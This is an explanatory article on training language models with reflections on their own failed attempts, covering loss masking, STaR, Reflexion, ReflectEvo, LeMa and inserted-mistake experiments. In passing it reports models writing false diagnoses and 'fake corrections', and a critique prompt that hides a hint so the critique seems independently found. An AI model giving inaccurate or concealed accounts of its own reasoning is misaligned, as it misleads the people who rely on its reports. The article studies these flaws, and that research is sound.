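# Self-reflection training data built from failed model attempts: how it is made and what it teaches

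## What a reflection training example contains and how a model is trained on it

Self-reflection training data are texts made from a language model's own mistakes. A typical example contains a problem, the model's wrong answer, an explanation of what went wrong, and a correct second answer. Researchers train the model further on many such examples, hoping that it will make fewer mistakes, or will notice and fix more of those it makes. They have tried this with mathematics and reasoning problems, software agents (models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results), and safety training.

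A *failed attempt* is a solution, an answer or a sequence of actions that did not pass a check. The check is called the *verifier*, and it may be an answer key, a unit test that runs code and compares its output with the expected one, or the final state of an environment such as a simulated web shop. The *reflection* is the text about what was wrong with the attempt and what to do instead, and the *correction* is the new attempt that follows. Some teams let the model write its own reflections, while others use a *teacher model*, a different and usually stronger one.

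### How a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

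Training uses the same quantity. For each token in a text, the training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to that token and computes a penalty of −log p. The penalty is 0.11 for a token given probability 0.9 and 2.30 for one given probability 0.1. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the total penalty. Pretraining does this on an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, notes that the loss function stays the same. The main change is that SFT usually excludes prompt tokens from the penalty, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

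Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model writes several answers to a question, a verifier scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert describes SFT as a per-token update towards one specific response, whereas reinforcement learning from feedback works on whole responses and can also push the model away from bad ones. Plain SFT can only train the model to imitate a token or exclude that token as a target, which matters a good deal when the training text contains mistakes.

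### One example, token by token

Here is an invented example in full. The last two columns show which parts count towards the loss.

| Part | Text | In the loss without masking | In the loss with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Notebooks cost 4 euros each, and every third notebook is free. What does a customer pay for 8? | no | no |
| Failed attempt | One notebook is free, so the customer pays for 7. 7 × 4 = 28 euros. | yes | no |
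| Reflection | The attempt counted one free notebook. With eight notebooks, both the third and the sixth are free. Subtract two. | yes | yes |
| Correction | Two notebooks are free, so the customer pays for 6. 6 × 4 = 24 euros. | yes | yes |

Write x for the problem and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of everything after it. The SFT loss is

L = −Σₜ mₜ · log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 1 if token t counts and 0 if it does not. Without masking, every mₜ is 1. Loss masking sets mₜ to 0 for the tokens of the failed attempt. The model still reads those tokens, since they stand in the context of everything that follows, but it gets no training in producing them. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, train with this formula and mask the wrong first answer in this way.

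Without masking, the loss is the sum of three parts, one each for the attempt, the reflection and the correction. The attempt tokens teach the model how to begin when it has seen only the problem. The reflection tokens teach it what to write after a problem and a wrong solution, and the correction tokens teach it what to write after a problem, a wrong solution and a reflection. Masking removes the attempt tokens from the loss and keeps the other two parts.

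Suppose the model has read only the problem and, before training, gives "One" a probability of 0.60 as its first word, "Two" 0.30, and some third word 0.10. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 study of training as a system of forces, gives the SFT gradient at each token as the prediction minus the target. With "One" as the target, the gradient is −0.40 for "One", +0.30 for "Two" and +0.10 for the third word. Training moves the model's raw scores in the opposite direction, and a step of half that size changes the three probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training has made the wrong opening more likely and the right one less likely when the model has read only the problem, which is the situation it will face with a fresh problem of this kind.

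The correct solution later in the same example does not undo this. Its "Two" comes after the reflection, where the model might already have given it a probability of 0.80, and the same training step raises that to 0.82. This trains the model to recover after a reflection. Masking removes the training on the failed attempt but keeps the training on the correct solution. Any change in first attempts must then come indirectly, through parameters the model uses both for first attempts and after reflections.

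The arithmetic shows the direction of the effect but not its size. When a wrong token is a training target, the push to make it more likely equals one minus its current probability, so a token at 0.95 gets a push of 0.05 and a token at 0.05 gets one of 0.95. A model's own habitual mistakes should therefore do less damage as targets than mistakes copied from another model that it would seldom make itself. Researchers call data *on-policy* when the model being trained produced them in its current state, and *off-policy* when they come from another model or an earlier state. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) compared masked and unmasked training directly, and masked training did better at both model sizes.

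In a word problem, it is obvious what to mask, but an agent's run may have fifty steps, and someone has to decide which ones are wrong.

- *SWE-Lego* (2026), on repairing software, searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the steps that caused them, except where the agent was reproducing a bug or running tests on purpose.
- *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a second model as critic. It labels each step of an unsuccessful run as good, unnecessary or harmful, and only the harmful steps get a weight of zero.
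- *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) gives each step a 0 or a 1 in the loss according to whether it is an error step.

Searching for error messages will miss a valid command that is part of a bad plan. A critic model can catch such a command, but it also makes mistakes.

### From failures to a training set

Most projects follow roughly the same pipeline. Suppose a team has 1,000 problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem once, and a verifier passes 600 attempts and fails 400. For each failure, the model or a teacher writes a reflection, and the model tries again with the reflection in its context. The verifier passes 160 of these retries. The team discards the other 240, filters the 160 for duplicates and malformed text, and trains on what is left.

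The training data usually includes some of the 600 successes too. Han and colleagues build two kinds of example: wrong first answers followed by a critique and a revision, and right first answers followed by a critique that confirms them and ends the text. Without the second kind, every reflection in the data would point out a fault, and the model could learn to do so every time, even when its answer was right.

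The natural baseline is *success-only fine-tuning*, also known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the 600 correct attempts alone. The 160 corrections add both reflections and 160 solved problems that are missing from the baseline's training data and are harder than average. A gain over the baseline might therefore come from the reflections or from the additional problems.

The filter tests only the correction's final answer, not the reflection, so an example with a wrong diagnosis and a lucky answer passes. How often this happens depends on the task. If the 1,000 problems were multiple-choice questions with five options, a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed at random among the other four would get about 100 of the 400 failures right. Lucky guesses are much less likely when the answer is an open-ended number, and even less likely when code must pass a good set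 of unit tests.

Keeping only the problems that the retry solves also gives the model the least practice on the problems it is worst at. Suppose 250 of the 400 failures are on moderately difficult problems, of which the retry solves 150, and the other 150 are on very hard problems, of which it solves 10. The very hard problems make up 38% of the failures but only 6% of the training set.

Real data sets built by sampling and filtering also lose hard problems. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a widely used set of synthetic solutions to competition problems and found that over half of the most difficult questions were missing, although the hardest level was the largest group in the original collection. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) likewise reports a lower share of difficult problems in self-generated data. The loss is partly due to the limited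 number of attempts per problem. With enough attempts, the models in *DART-Math* reached a correct answer on more than 99% of a set of test problems. But more attempts also produce more correct answers reached by bad reasoning, which the filter cannot separate from those reached by sound reasoning.

### Where the method comes from

The best-known early attempt to get training data from failed problems is *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). It starts from a loop in which a model writes a chain of reasoning and an answer for each question, the researchers fine-tune it on the reasoning that led to right answers, and the improved model repeats the process. The loop stalls because problems the model cannot solve add no training data. *STaR* therefore gives the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint and has it write reasoning that leads there.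 If the reasoning ends in the right answer, the researchers delete the hint and train on the result as if the model had found it unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, these hints raised the share of training questions in use from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they hardly helped. Hinted reasoning supplied only 0.5% of the training problems, more than 70% of the problems never entered training, and accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is weak by present standards, so the accuracies are only of historical interest, but the pattern is still useful. Knowing the answer helped most where a plausible justification was easy to write. Zelikman and colleagues also found some empty justifications, which merely asserted that the question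 implied the answer.

STaR uses failed attempts only to select problems, and its training texts contain neither the attempts nor any reflections on them. Reflections as a separate kind of text became widely known a year later through *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a method that involves no training. An agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model writes a short note on what went wrong. The note goes into a memory, usually holding one to three notes, that the agent reads before its next try at the same task.

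With this arrangement, an agent completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks over 12 rounds of trials, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, writing a reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the agent its last attempt. A weakness of this second experiment is that the experimenters used the correct answer to decide whether the agent should try again. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) class such set-ups as unrealistic because a deployed system has no answer key.

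The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes training-time correction, which changes the model's parameters, from post-hoc correction, which revises an output after the model has produced it. It gives STaR as an example of the first and places Reflexion in the second. Reflexion's notes leave the parameters unchanged, so deleting them returns the model to what it was before.

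Current pipelines tend to combine the two ideas by using a reflection as the hint and then removing it. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use software tools. An analyser model finds the first wrong step in a failed run. The researchers restore the environment to its state just before that step, add a short recovery rule drawn from comparing failed and successful runs, and let the agent continue. They keep the continuation only if it completes the task, and they delete the rule before SFT. In a second type of example, the agent restarts the task from the beginning with the rule in view. In a third, a simulated user gives the correction partway through the run, and this message stays in the training text because a deployed agent would see it too.

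What the model practises depends on what the training example includes. If the text includes both the mistake and the reflection, the model practises reflecting. If the recovery rule is removed, it practises acting well from a given point without that help. If the run restarts from the beginning, the stored example looks like any other first-try success, even though an earlier run failed on the same task.

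### What the model may have gained

If the trained model scores higher, it may have become better at solving problems on the first try, at detecting its errors, or at correcting them. A model may instead learn only the style of reflection, which doesn't raise scores by itself but is easy to mistake for these improvements when reading transcripts.

*First-try accuracy* is the share of problems solved before any reflection or second attempt. *Correction gain* is second-try accuracy minus first-try accuracy. If a model solves 60% of problems on the first try and 64% on the second, and training raises these to 67% and 70%, its final score rises six points but its correction gain falls from four points to three. Someone who saw only the final score might conclude that the model had learned to fix its mistakes. This can happen in practice. *First Try Matters* (2025) traced the benefit of reflection-rich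 training data to better first answers. Correction gain is a net figure, because a second try can also spoil a right answer.

A model's rate of detecting its own errors can differ widely from its rate of correcting them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on grade-school problems that they had got wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27% of them when told to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. A model can evidently repair an answer by solving the problem again, without identifying the fault. The detection figures cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would score 100%. A fair test also has to count false alarms on correct solutions. For models that work from prompting alone, Kamoi and colleagues identify producing the feedback as the bottleneck.

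Models easily pick up phrases like "wait, let me check that", but using them is weak evidence that a model can correct its mistakes. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) measured how often models explicitly flag an error separately from whether they then solve the task. Flagging rose steadily during pretraining, so models already do some of it before any fine-tuning on failures. *FoE* (2026) describes a "fake correction", in which the model changes the wording but keeps the same faulty logic. Han and colleagues found that over 90% of revisions in long reasoning texts did not change whether the answer was correct. Counting revisions is therefore a poor way to measure correction, though the figure does not mean that 90% of corrections fail, since many of the revisions were harmless rechecks of correct answers.

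The choice of test problems also matters. *Repair* is success on a retry of the task that produced the reflection, such as getting 24 euros on the second try at the notebook problem. *Transfer* is improvement on tasks that supplied no training data. An example of near transfer is solving a new word problem in which every fourth ferry ticket is free, while far transfer might be writing a program that correctly skips every third item in a list.

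Repair is by far the weakest evidence of the three, because a reflection can nearly give the answer away, as "subtract two" does here. It is weaker still after fine-tuning, because the training text contained the solution and the model may be reproducing it. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures repair separately from performance on new tasks, in agents that store lessons outside the model. The agent retries each failed task once, from its starting state, right after recording its lesson. The stored lessons are also tested on a fixed set of tasks that the agent has never seen. The two results often disagree, and a gain on the retried tasks doesn't guarantee a gain on the new ones.

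## ReflectEvo: small models trained on reflections about their own wrong answers

In *ReflectEvo*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried to improve small language models by training them on reflections the models had written about their own wrong answers. They used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, open models with seven to nine billion parameters that are now several generations old. Their data set, ReflectEvo-460k, has 461,799 training samples.

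### Building the data set

The questions come from 17 sources. LogiQA supplies multiple-choice logical reasoning questions, MATH competition math problems, and MBPP short Python programming tasks. The other 14 come from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, and cover areas such as social situations, causal judgement and reading comprehension.

The answer key serves as the verifier. The same model writes the failed attempt, the reflection and the second answer. Before it reflects, it is told only that its attempt was incorrect, not what the right answer is.

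To get varied reflections, Li and colleagues built each instruction from three parts. The model has to go through the failed solution (step by step or quickly), look for one of eight kinds of fault, such as a miscalculation or a misread question, and make a plan (high-level or low-level). That gives 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 instructions. For each source, the team picked five or six at random and sampled two reflections per instruction, so one wrong answer yields 10 or 12 reflections, each with one second answer. In the prompt, they forbade the model to give the answer directly and threatened punishment for going over 100 words. The reflections still average 250 tokens, which is well over 100 words.

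Only 14% of the second answers were right. The share ran from 4% on questions about a given context to 40% on causal reasoning, and Mistral's reflections on MATH were so poor that the team threw them out. The rest went into three training sets:

- *Successful reflections* (60,728 examples) are reflections followed by a right second answer, stored with that answer.
- *Outcome pairs* (279,458) match two reflections on the same wrong answer, one followed by a right second answer and the other by a wrong one.
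- *Judged pairs* (121,613) match two reflections that both preceded right answers. GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, picked the better one.

The headline figure adds the three together, so it counts many reflections several times. Each successful reflection appears in an average of four to five outcome pairs. LogiQA accounts for just over half of all samples, MATH for a fifth and MBPP for 2%.

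### Four ways of training on it

Two of the training variants are SFT on the successful reflections, with the failed attempt masked. In the one-stage variant, the model learns to produce the reflection and the second answer together. In the two-stage variant, it first learns to produce the reflection r from the question and the failed attempt, written together as x, and then learns to produce the second answer a from x and r. Since

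−log P(r, a | x) = −log P(r | x) − log P(a | x, r),

both variants train on the same two terms, and only the order differs. The team also used different techniques for the two, however. One-stage training adjusted a small set of added parameters on a compressed copy of the model, while two-stage training changed every parameter. A difference in their scores may therefore have nothing to do with the staging.

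The other two variants use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts. For a preferred reflection r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log(P(r⁺|x) / P₀(r⁺|x)) − log(P(r⁻|x) / P₀(r⁻|x)) ] )

where P₀ is the untrained model, P the model in training, σ the logistic function and β a constant, here 0.01. At the start P equals P₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred reflection by 20 and lowers that of the rejected one by 30. The bracket is then 50, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. DPO can thus also push a model away from a bad reflection. Li and colleagues ran it once on the outcome pairs and once on the judged pairs, and in both cases only the reflections entered the loss.

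Outcome pairs are noisy because the model retried only once after each reflection. A lucky or unlucky retry decides whether DPO treats the reflection as good or bad.

### What the trained models gained

The team tested on 500 questions from each benchmark. The untrained model gave the first answers, which were checked against the answer key, and the trained model reflected on the wrong ones and tried again. The published code, bigai-nlco's *ReflectEvo*, also uses one model for the first answers and another for the reflections. Because only wrong answers were retried, the correction gain could not be negative. The main results don't show whether training improved first answers, because the trained model did not give any.

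The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column gives the range over the four training variants.

| Model | Benchmark | First try | Untrained, plain retry | Untrained, with reflection | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | LogiQA | 30.2 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 39.2–49.4 |
| | MATH | 14.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 14.5–23.6 |
| | MBPP | 28.4 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 29.6–48.8 |
| | BIG-bench | 38.2 | 52.4 | 51.0 | 45.4–71.2 |
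| Mistral-7B | LogiQA | 28.8 | 31.2 | 34.2 | 38.0–48.8 |
| | MBPP | 20.4 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 20.8–24.0 |
| | BIG-bench | 36.6 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 48.4–71.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | LogiQA | 47.6 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 60.6–63.0 |
| | MATH | 34.6 | 40.4 | 40.0 | 35.0–40.0 |
| | MBPP | 54.4 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 56.8–59.4 |
| | BIG-bench | 61.2 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 67.0–78.4 |

Llama and Mistral made large gains on LogiQA and BIG-bench, and on BIG-bench the best variant of each model beat a larger model of the same family without this training. Gemma, initially the strongest of the three, gained almost nothing over a plain retry. No variant was best in every case. One-stage SFT took Llama to 71.2% on BIG-bench but left it at 29.6% on MBPP, far below the 44.0% it reached with a plain retry. Reporting the best of four variants also somewhat overstates the gains, since a score on 500 questions has a standard error of about two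 points.

The LogiQA gains look less impressive given how much a model can infer from being told its answer is incorrect. Ecosyste.ms' *LogiQA* page, a catalogue entry for the data set, lists four options per question. A program that eliminated Llama's wrong choice and picked at random among the other three would score 30.2 + 69.8/3 = 53.5%. No variant of Llama reached that, and Mistral and Gemma also stayed below their equivalents of 52.5% and 65.1%. The untrained models evidently tend to repeat their first choice or switch to another wrong one, and some of what training taught them may simply be to choose a different option. On a yes-or-no question, such as those in StrategyQA (one of the BIG-bench sources), "incorrect" reveals the right answer.

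The results by task type fit this suspicion. Llama's second try improved on its first by 59 points in commonsense reasoning and 36 in social reasoning, but by only 10 in mathematics and 2 in coding, where ruling out one answer hardly helps. Li and colleagues instead attribute the coding result to a lack of detailed criticism of individual steps in the reflections, and both explanations may be true.

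Llama fine-tuned only on questions and answers, without reasoning or reflections, came close to the best LogiQA result. It got 46.6% right on the first try, without using an answer key to choose which questions to retry. If it had then retried its errors and fixed 12% of them, as the untrained Llama did, it would have reached about 53%, though this estimate is rough because its remaining errors might have been harder to fix. STaR, which the same team ran as a comparison, reached 40.0% on the first try. ReflectEvo doesn't include the experiment that would isolate the value of reflections, which is to fine-tune only on successes and then allow the same retry. On MATH, where a model needs to write out its working, training only on questions and answers did badly, at 10.0%.

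Li and colleagues also trained Llama on one source and tested it on another. Training on BIG-bench raised LogiQA accuracy to 52.0%, more than one-stage training on LogiQA itself achieved, and training on LogiQA raised BIG-bench accuracy to 60.0%. These gains could come from better reasoning or from better guessing among the answer options, and the tests don't separate the two. No other source helped with MATH, where scores stayed between 14.4% and 14.6%, and every other source lowered MBPP accuracy, from 45.8% with untrained reflection to between 28.8% and 36.2%.

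The method transferred to other models with mixed results. The Llama reflector, trained on LogiQA, raised Mistral's accuracy from 28.8% to 45.8%. It raised Gemma's from 47.6% to 57.2%, but Gemma reached 63.0% by retrying on its own. With two-stage SFT, Mistral reached 38.0% when trained on reflections written by Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 48.8% when trained on its own reflections. The other three variants scored within about two points of their earlier results.

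Li and colleagues also repeated the LogiQA test without the answer key, letting the untrained Llama judge which first answers were wrong. Three variants barely changed, and the two-stage model rose slightly, to 50.2%. The one-stage model dropped from 43.8% to 32.8%, losing most of its gain.

### Reflections from a teacher

Before ReflectEvo, such texts usually came from a stronger model. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (LeMa; An, Ma and colleagues, 2023) collected wrong solutions from several models and had GPT-4 correct them. For each one, GPT-4 identified the incorrect step, explained the mistake and finished the solution from there. It did not see the answer key, which the researchers used afterwards to discard corrections with a wrong final answer. This left 12,523 examples from the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 6,306 from MATH and 7,241 from CommonsenseQA.

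LeMa mixed these with ordinary worked solutions and tested the trained models on their first tries, with no correction step. It therefore measures whether the training improves first answers, a question *ReflectEvo* leaves open. Across five models and five benchmarks, accuracy was higher in every case than after fine-tuning on worked solutions alone, by 0.3 to 4.6 points. The largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, went from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 25.0% on MATH.

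LeMa also controls for the extra solved problems that corrections add to the training data. An and colleagues took the corrected solution from each correction and added it to the baseline as an ordinary worked example, so that both training sets covered the same questions. LeMa still did better with all but the smallest of the five models. When the amount of training text was also equal, it led on GSM8K by 1.4 points with the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.5 points with the 13-billion-parameter one. Removing the explanations from the data lowered accuracy markedly, while removing the label of the incorrect step had a smaller effect. This is fairly good evidence that training on explained mistakes improves first-try accuracy, although the effect is small.

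The choice of teacher mattered a lot. An and colleagues rated 50 of GPT-4's corrections by hand and found four poor ones, whereas nearly half of 20 corrections by the weaker GPT-3.5 were poor. GPT-4 corrected 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's wrong solutions on MATH but only 8.0% of its own, at least partly because its own failures were on harder problems. A model that writes its own corrections has the same difficulty, since it has just failed at the problem.

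*ReflectEvo* includes a direct comparison of the two sources, for Llama on LogiQA. The figures are accuracy in percent after the second try.

| Training | Llama's own reflections | GPT-4o's reflections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 46.2 |
| SFT, one stage | 43.8 | 52.0 |
| SFT, two stages | 49.4 | 41.2 |
| DPO, outcome pairs | 41.8 | 48.8 |
| DPO, judged pairs | 39.2 | 48.0 |

The teacher's reflections gave better results in every row except two-stage SFT, where Llama's own were ahead by eight points. But the teacher was already ten points ahead before any training, so training added at most 5.8 points with GPT-4o's reflections and up to 13.2 with Llama's own. GPT-4o may also be able to answer a question that Llama got wrong, in which case its reflection gives Llama a solution as well as a diagnosis. The comparison covers one model and one benchmark, so it supports little beyond Li and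 colleagues' view that better reflections help. *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) still uses a teacher because small models' reflections on their own work can be superficial.

### What the filter lets through

The two sample reflections in *ReflectEvo*, both on MATH test problems, show that a filter that checks only the second answer can let flawed reflections through. In the first, the model had to simplify (9x² + 3x + 7) + (3x² + 7x⁵ + 2) and answered 12x² + 3x⁵ + 9. In its reflection, the model rightly objects to the term 3x⁵ and sensibly plans to start with the highest power. It also criticises the 9, claiming that "there was no constant term in the original expression", but there were two, 7 and 2, which add up to 9. The second answer, 7x⁵ + 12x² + 3x + 9, is correct and keeps the 9, so the model got the problem right by ignoring part of its own reflection.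 Li and colleagues present this reflection as precisely identifying the causes of the error.

The other problem was (i/4)⁴, where i is the square root of −1. The model answered −1/16 because it squared i/4 instead of raising it to the fourth power. In its reflection, it blamed the error on using i² = 1, which it had not done, and added the empty advice to "carefully evaluate each power". Its retry gave 1/16, but the correct answer is 1/256. Both reflections contain a false diagnosis. The filter would reject the second reflection because the retry failed, but would pass the first. SFT would then train the model to write the first reflection's false sentence about the constant term along with the true one about 3x⁵.

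Teacher-written data also has this weakness, though less often. In one of the four poor corrections in LeMa, the question asks how many photos Tom has. The failed attempt correctly calculated that Tim has 52, then gave that as Tom's number. GPT-4 reached the right answer, 38, but wrongly blamed the subtraction that had produced 52. In a better example, an attempt left the first of three jars out of a total. GPT-4 accurately identified the specific error to fix, writing that the attempt "only adds the marbles from the second and third jars".

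Even when a reflection is true, it may not be the reason the second answer was right. Untrained Llama fixed 12% of its LogiQA errors on a plain retry and 9% when it reflected first. On BIG-bench the figures were 23% and 21%. Many reflections in the successful set were therefore probably followed by answers that would have been right without them. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) included a similar control in a test of nine models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Merely telling a model that its answer was wrong improved the results of all nine. A better way to filter reflections would be to sample several second answers with the reflection and several without it, and keep the reflection only if it raised the success rate. This takes many times more computation than one retry.

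Li and colleagues measured how closely each reflection resembled the second attempt in meaning, to see whether reflection was linked to success. On four sources, including StrategyQA, accuracy was higher where the resemblance was closer. On MATH and MBPP, there was no trend or a slightly negative one. A close resemblance shows that the model stayed with the topic of its reflection, but it would also arise if the reflection had already given the answer away.

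### Reflections written with the answer in view

Several projects give the reflecting model the right answer, which should make its diagnosis easier but also lets it work backwards. In the notebook problem, a model that knows the answer is 24 euros can see that the attempt's 28 is one notebook too high and write "subtract two" without counting the free notebooks. If the researchers then delete the answer from the training text, the trained model has to predict "subtract two" from the problem and the failed attempt alone. It can learn either to solve the problem or to state corrections it has no grounds for.

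*ReflectEvo* mostly avoids this, because the reflecting model never receives the correct answer. The judged pairs are an exception, since GPT-4o had the correct answer when it chose between two reflections and may have favoured the one that pointed more directly to that answer.

Other teams deliberately give the critic the answer or a hint. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (2024), a small model writes critiques with a correct solution as a hint, and each critique has to end by stating that solution's answer. The filter keeps critiques that lead to a correct revision, an easy test to pass when the critique contains the answer. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the critic sees a reference solution that the researchers later leave out of the training input. Overall, 51.4% of these critiques passed validation, with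 rates ranging from 91.8% on GSM8K to 27.1% on olympiad problems. The prompt in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the critic a hint based on test results and forbids any mention of it, so the critique reads as if the critic had found the fault unaided.

Removing the answer completely from a reflection is hard. Renze and Guven showed their models the right answer, then deleted every answer label and answer text from the reflections. They acknowledge that the remaining explanations, instructions and worked solutions still led indirectly to the answer. Reflections with more information also produced larger gains.

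Small models' hints seem to help little once they can't directly reveal the answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their wrong reasoning and the right answer, and asked for a hint that would help without revealing the answer. They rejected hints that contained the answer and masked it if three attempts failed. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average with these hints, including any gain a plain retry would have produced. Longer hints went with smaller gains, and the hints that worked used nearly the same keywords as those that did not. A filter based only on wording would therefore have trouble separating useful reflections from useless ones.

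## Mistakes added to grade-school maths data: a controlled experiment

The experiments so far began with language models already trained on an enormous and mostly unrecorded body of text. That text may have included thousands of worked corrections, so it is hard to tell what the models learned from a new set of reflections. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on maths problems generated by a program. They knew every token in the training data and chose where each mistake went.

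The researchers did not trust a stronger model to supply the mistakes. When GPT-4o got the first line of a solution wrong, its replies sometimes still justified that line even after they pointed out the error.

### The problems and the inserted mistakes

The program, iGSM, writes problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of bags in the studios of several schools. Ye and colleagues took out most of the arithmetic by having the solutions combine only two numbers at a time and work modulo 23, where counting restarts at 0 after 22 (so 17 + 13 = 7). Finding the right order of steps is still difficult, because a solver can work out a quantity only after working out everything it depends on. The program has more than 90 trillion solution templates, too many for a model to memorise. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could not solve problems that took more than ten operations.

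The most common mistake on these problems is to start on a quantity too early, and this is the mistake that Ye and colleagues inserted. Here is part of one of their solutions, reworded, with one wrong start:

1. School daypacks in each dance studio: 17.
2. School daypacks in each film studio: go back.
3. Messenger backpacks in each film studio: 13.
4. Film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 7.
5. School daypacks in each film studio: 12 + 13 + 7 = 9.

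Line 2 is a mistake because it needs the results of lines 3 and 4. "Go back" stands for a single special token, the back token, which replaces the reflection. It marks the error without explaining it, and the correction follows immediately.

The *retry rate* p sets how many mistakes there are. Before each correct step, the program inserts a wrong start with probability p, and after each wrong start it inserts another with the same probability. This gives an average of p/(1 − p) wrong starts per correct step, which is one for every four correct steps at p = 0.2 and one for every correct step at p = 0.5.

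The models used the GPT-2 small architecture, with about 120 million parameters. One group trained on problems of up to 15 operations and was tested on problems of up to 23. The other trained on problems of up to 21 operations and was tested on problems of up to 32. Based on the published settings, each model in the first group trained on about 39 billion tokens, and each in the second on about 52 billion. Because the number of tokens was the same within a group, models with more mistakes in their data saw fewer problems.

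Only the inserted mistakes differed, so any difference in accuracy larger than chance must come from them. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the mistakes, because the models' size, data and training method all differ.

### Accuracy, error rate and masking

A program checked every step of each solution as well as the final answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without masking the wrong starts. Ye and colleagues tested each model on 4,096 problems of each kind, so the random choice of problems accounts for well under a percentage point. Each figure is the best result from two training runs and two ways of generating text.

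| Retry rate | 23 operations | 23, masked | 32 operations | 32, masked | Average of 30 tests | Average, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 77.7 | – | 84.0 | – | 91.8 | – |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 86.9 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 87.8 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 93.9 | 96.2 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

Adding mistakes with corrections to the training data improved accuracy, and adding more of them improved it further. The failure rate on the 23-operation problems fell from 22% to 6%. All the models already scored 99% or higher on problems of the length used in training.

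Models trained on these mistakes made few of their own at a retry rate of 0.2. Even without masking, their correct solutions contained fewer than 0.3 wrong starts per problem. At a retry rate of 0.5, the number rose to between two and four, and masking lowered it. If two quantities are ready to calculate, eight are not, and the retry rate is 0.5, each ready quantity comes next in 25% of cases and each of the others in about 6%, so a program that always picks the most probable continuation picks a correct one. The models also added almost no unnecessary calculations.

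This explains why masking made so little difference, and why the finding may not carry over to other data. In the notebook problem, unmasked training made one particular wrong answer more likely. Here the wrong starts are random, so no single one becomes likely. A software agent is more likely to repeat the same mistakes, and masking them improved *SWE-Lego*'s results by over two points.

A wrong token can also do harm as context, by misleading later predictions, which masking doesn't prevent. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) tested this by replacing some tokens in pretraining text with predictable wrong ones. Masking the wrong tokens repaired none of the damage, but labelling them as unreliable repaired 39% of it in one model and 41% in another. The back token may work similarly in the maths data, since it marks the step before it as one to disregard.

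Mistakes are less useful when they aren't corrected. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, some of them completely flawed and left uncorrected. With up to a quarter of the solutions flawed, the model did about as well as when it was trained on human-written solutions. Beyond that, its accuracy fell steadily.

### Detecting a mistake and correcting it

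Ye and colleagues also tested whether models trained only on error-free solutions could recognise a wrong start. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a quantity was ready to calculate. The probe was right 99% of the time over all possible quantities.

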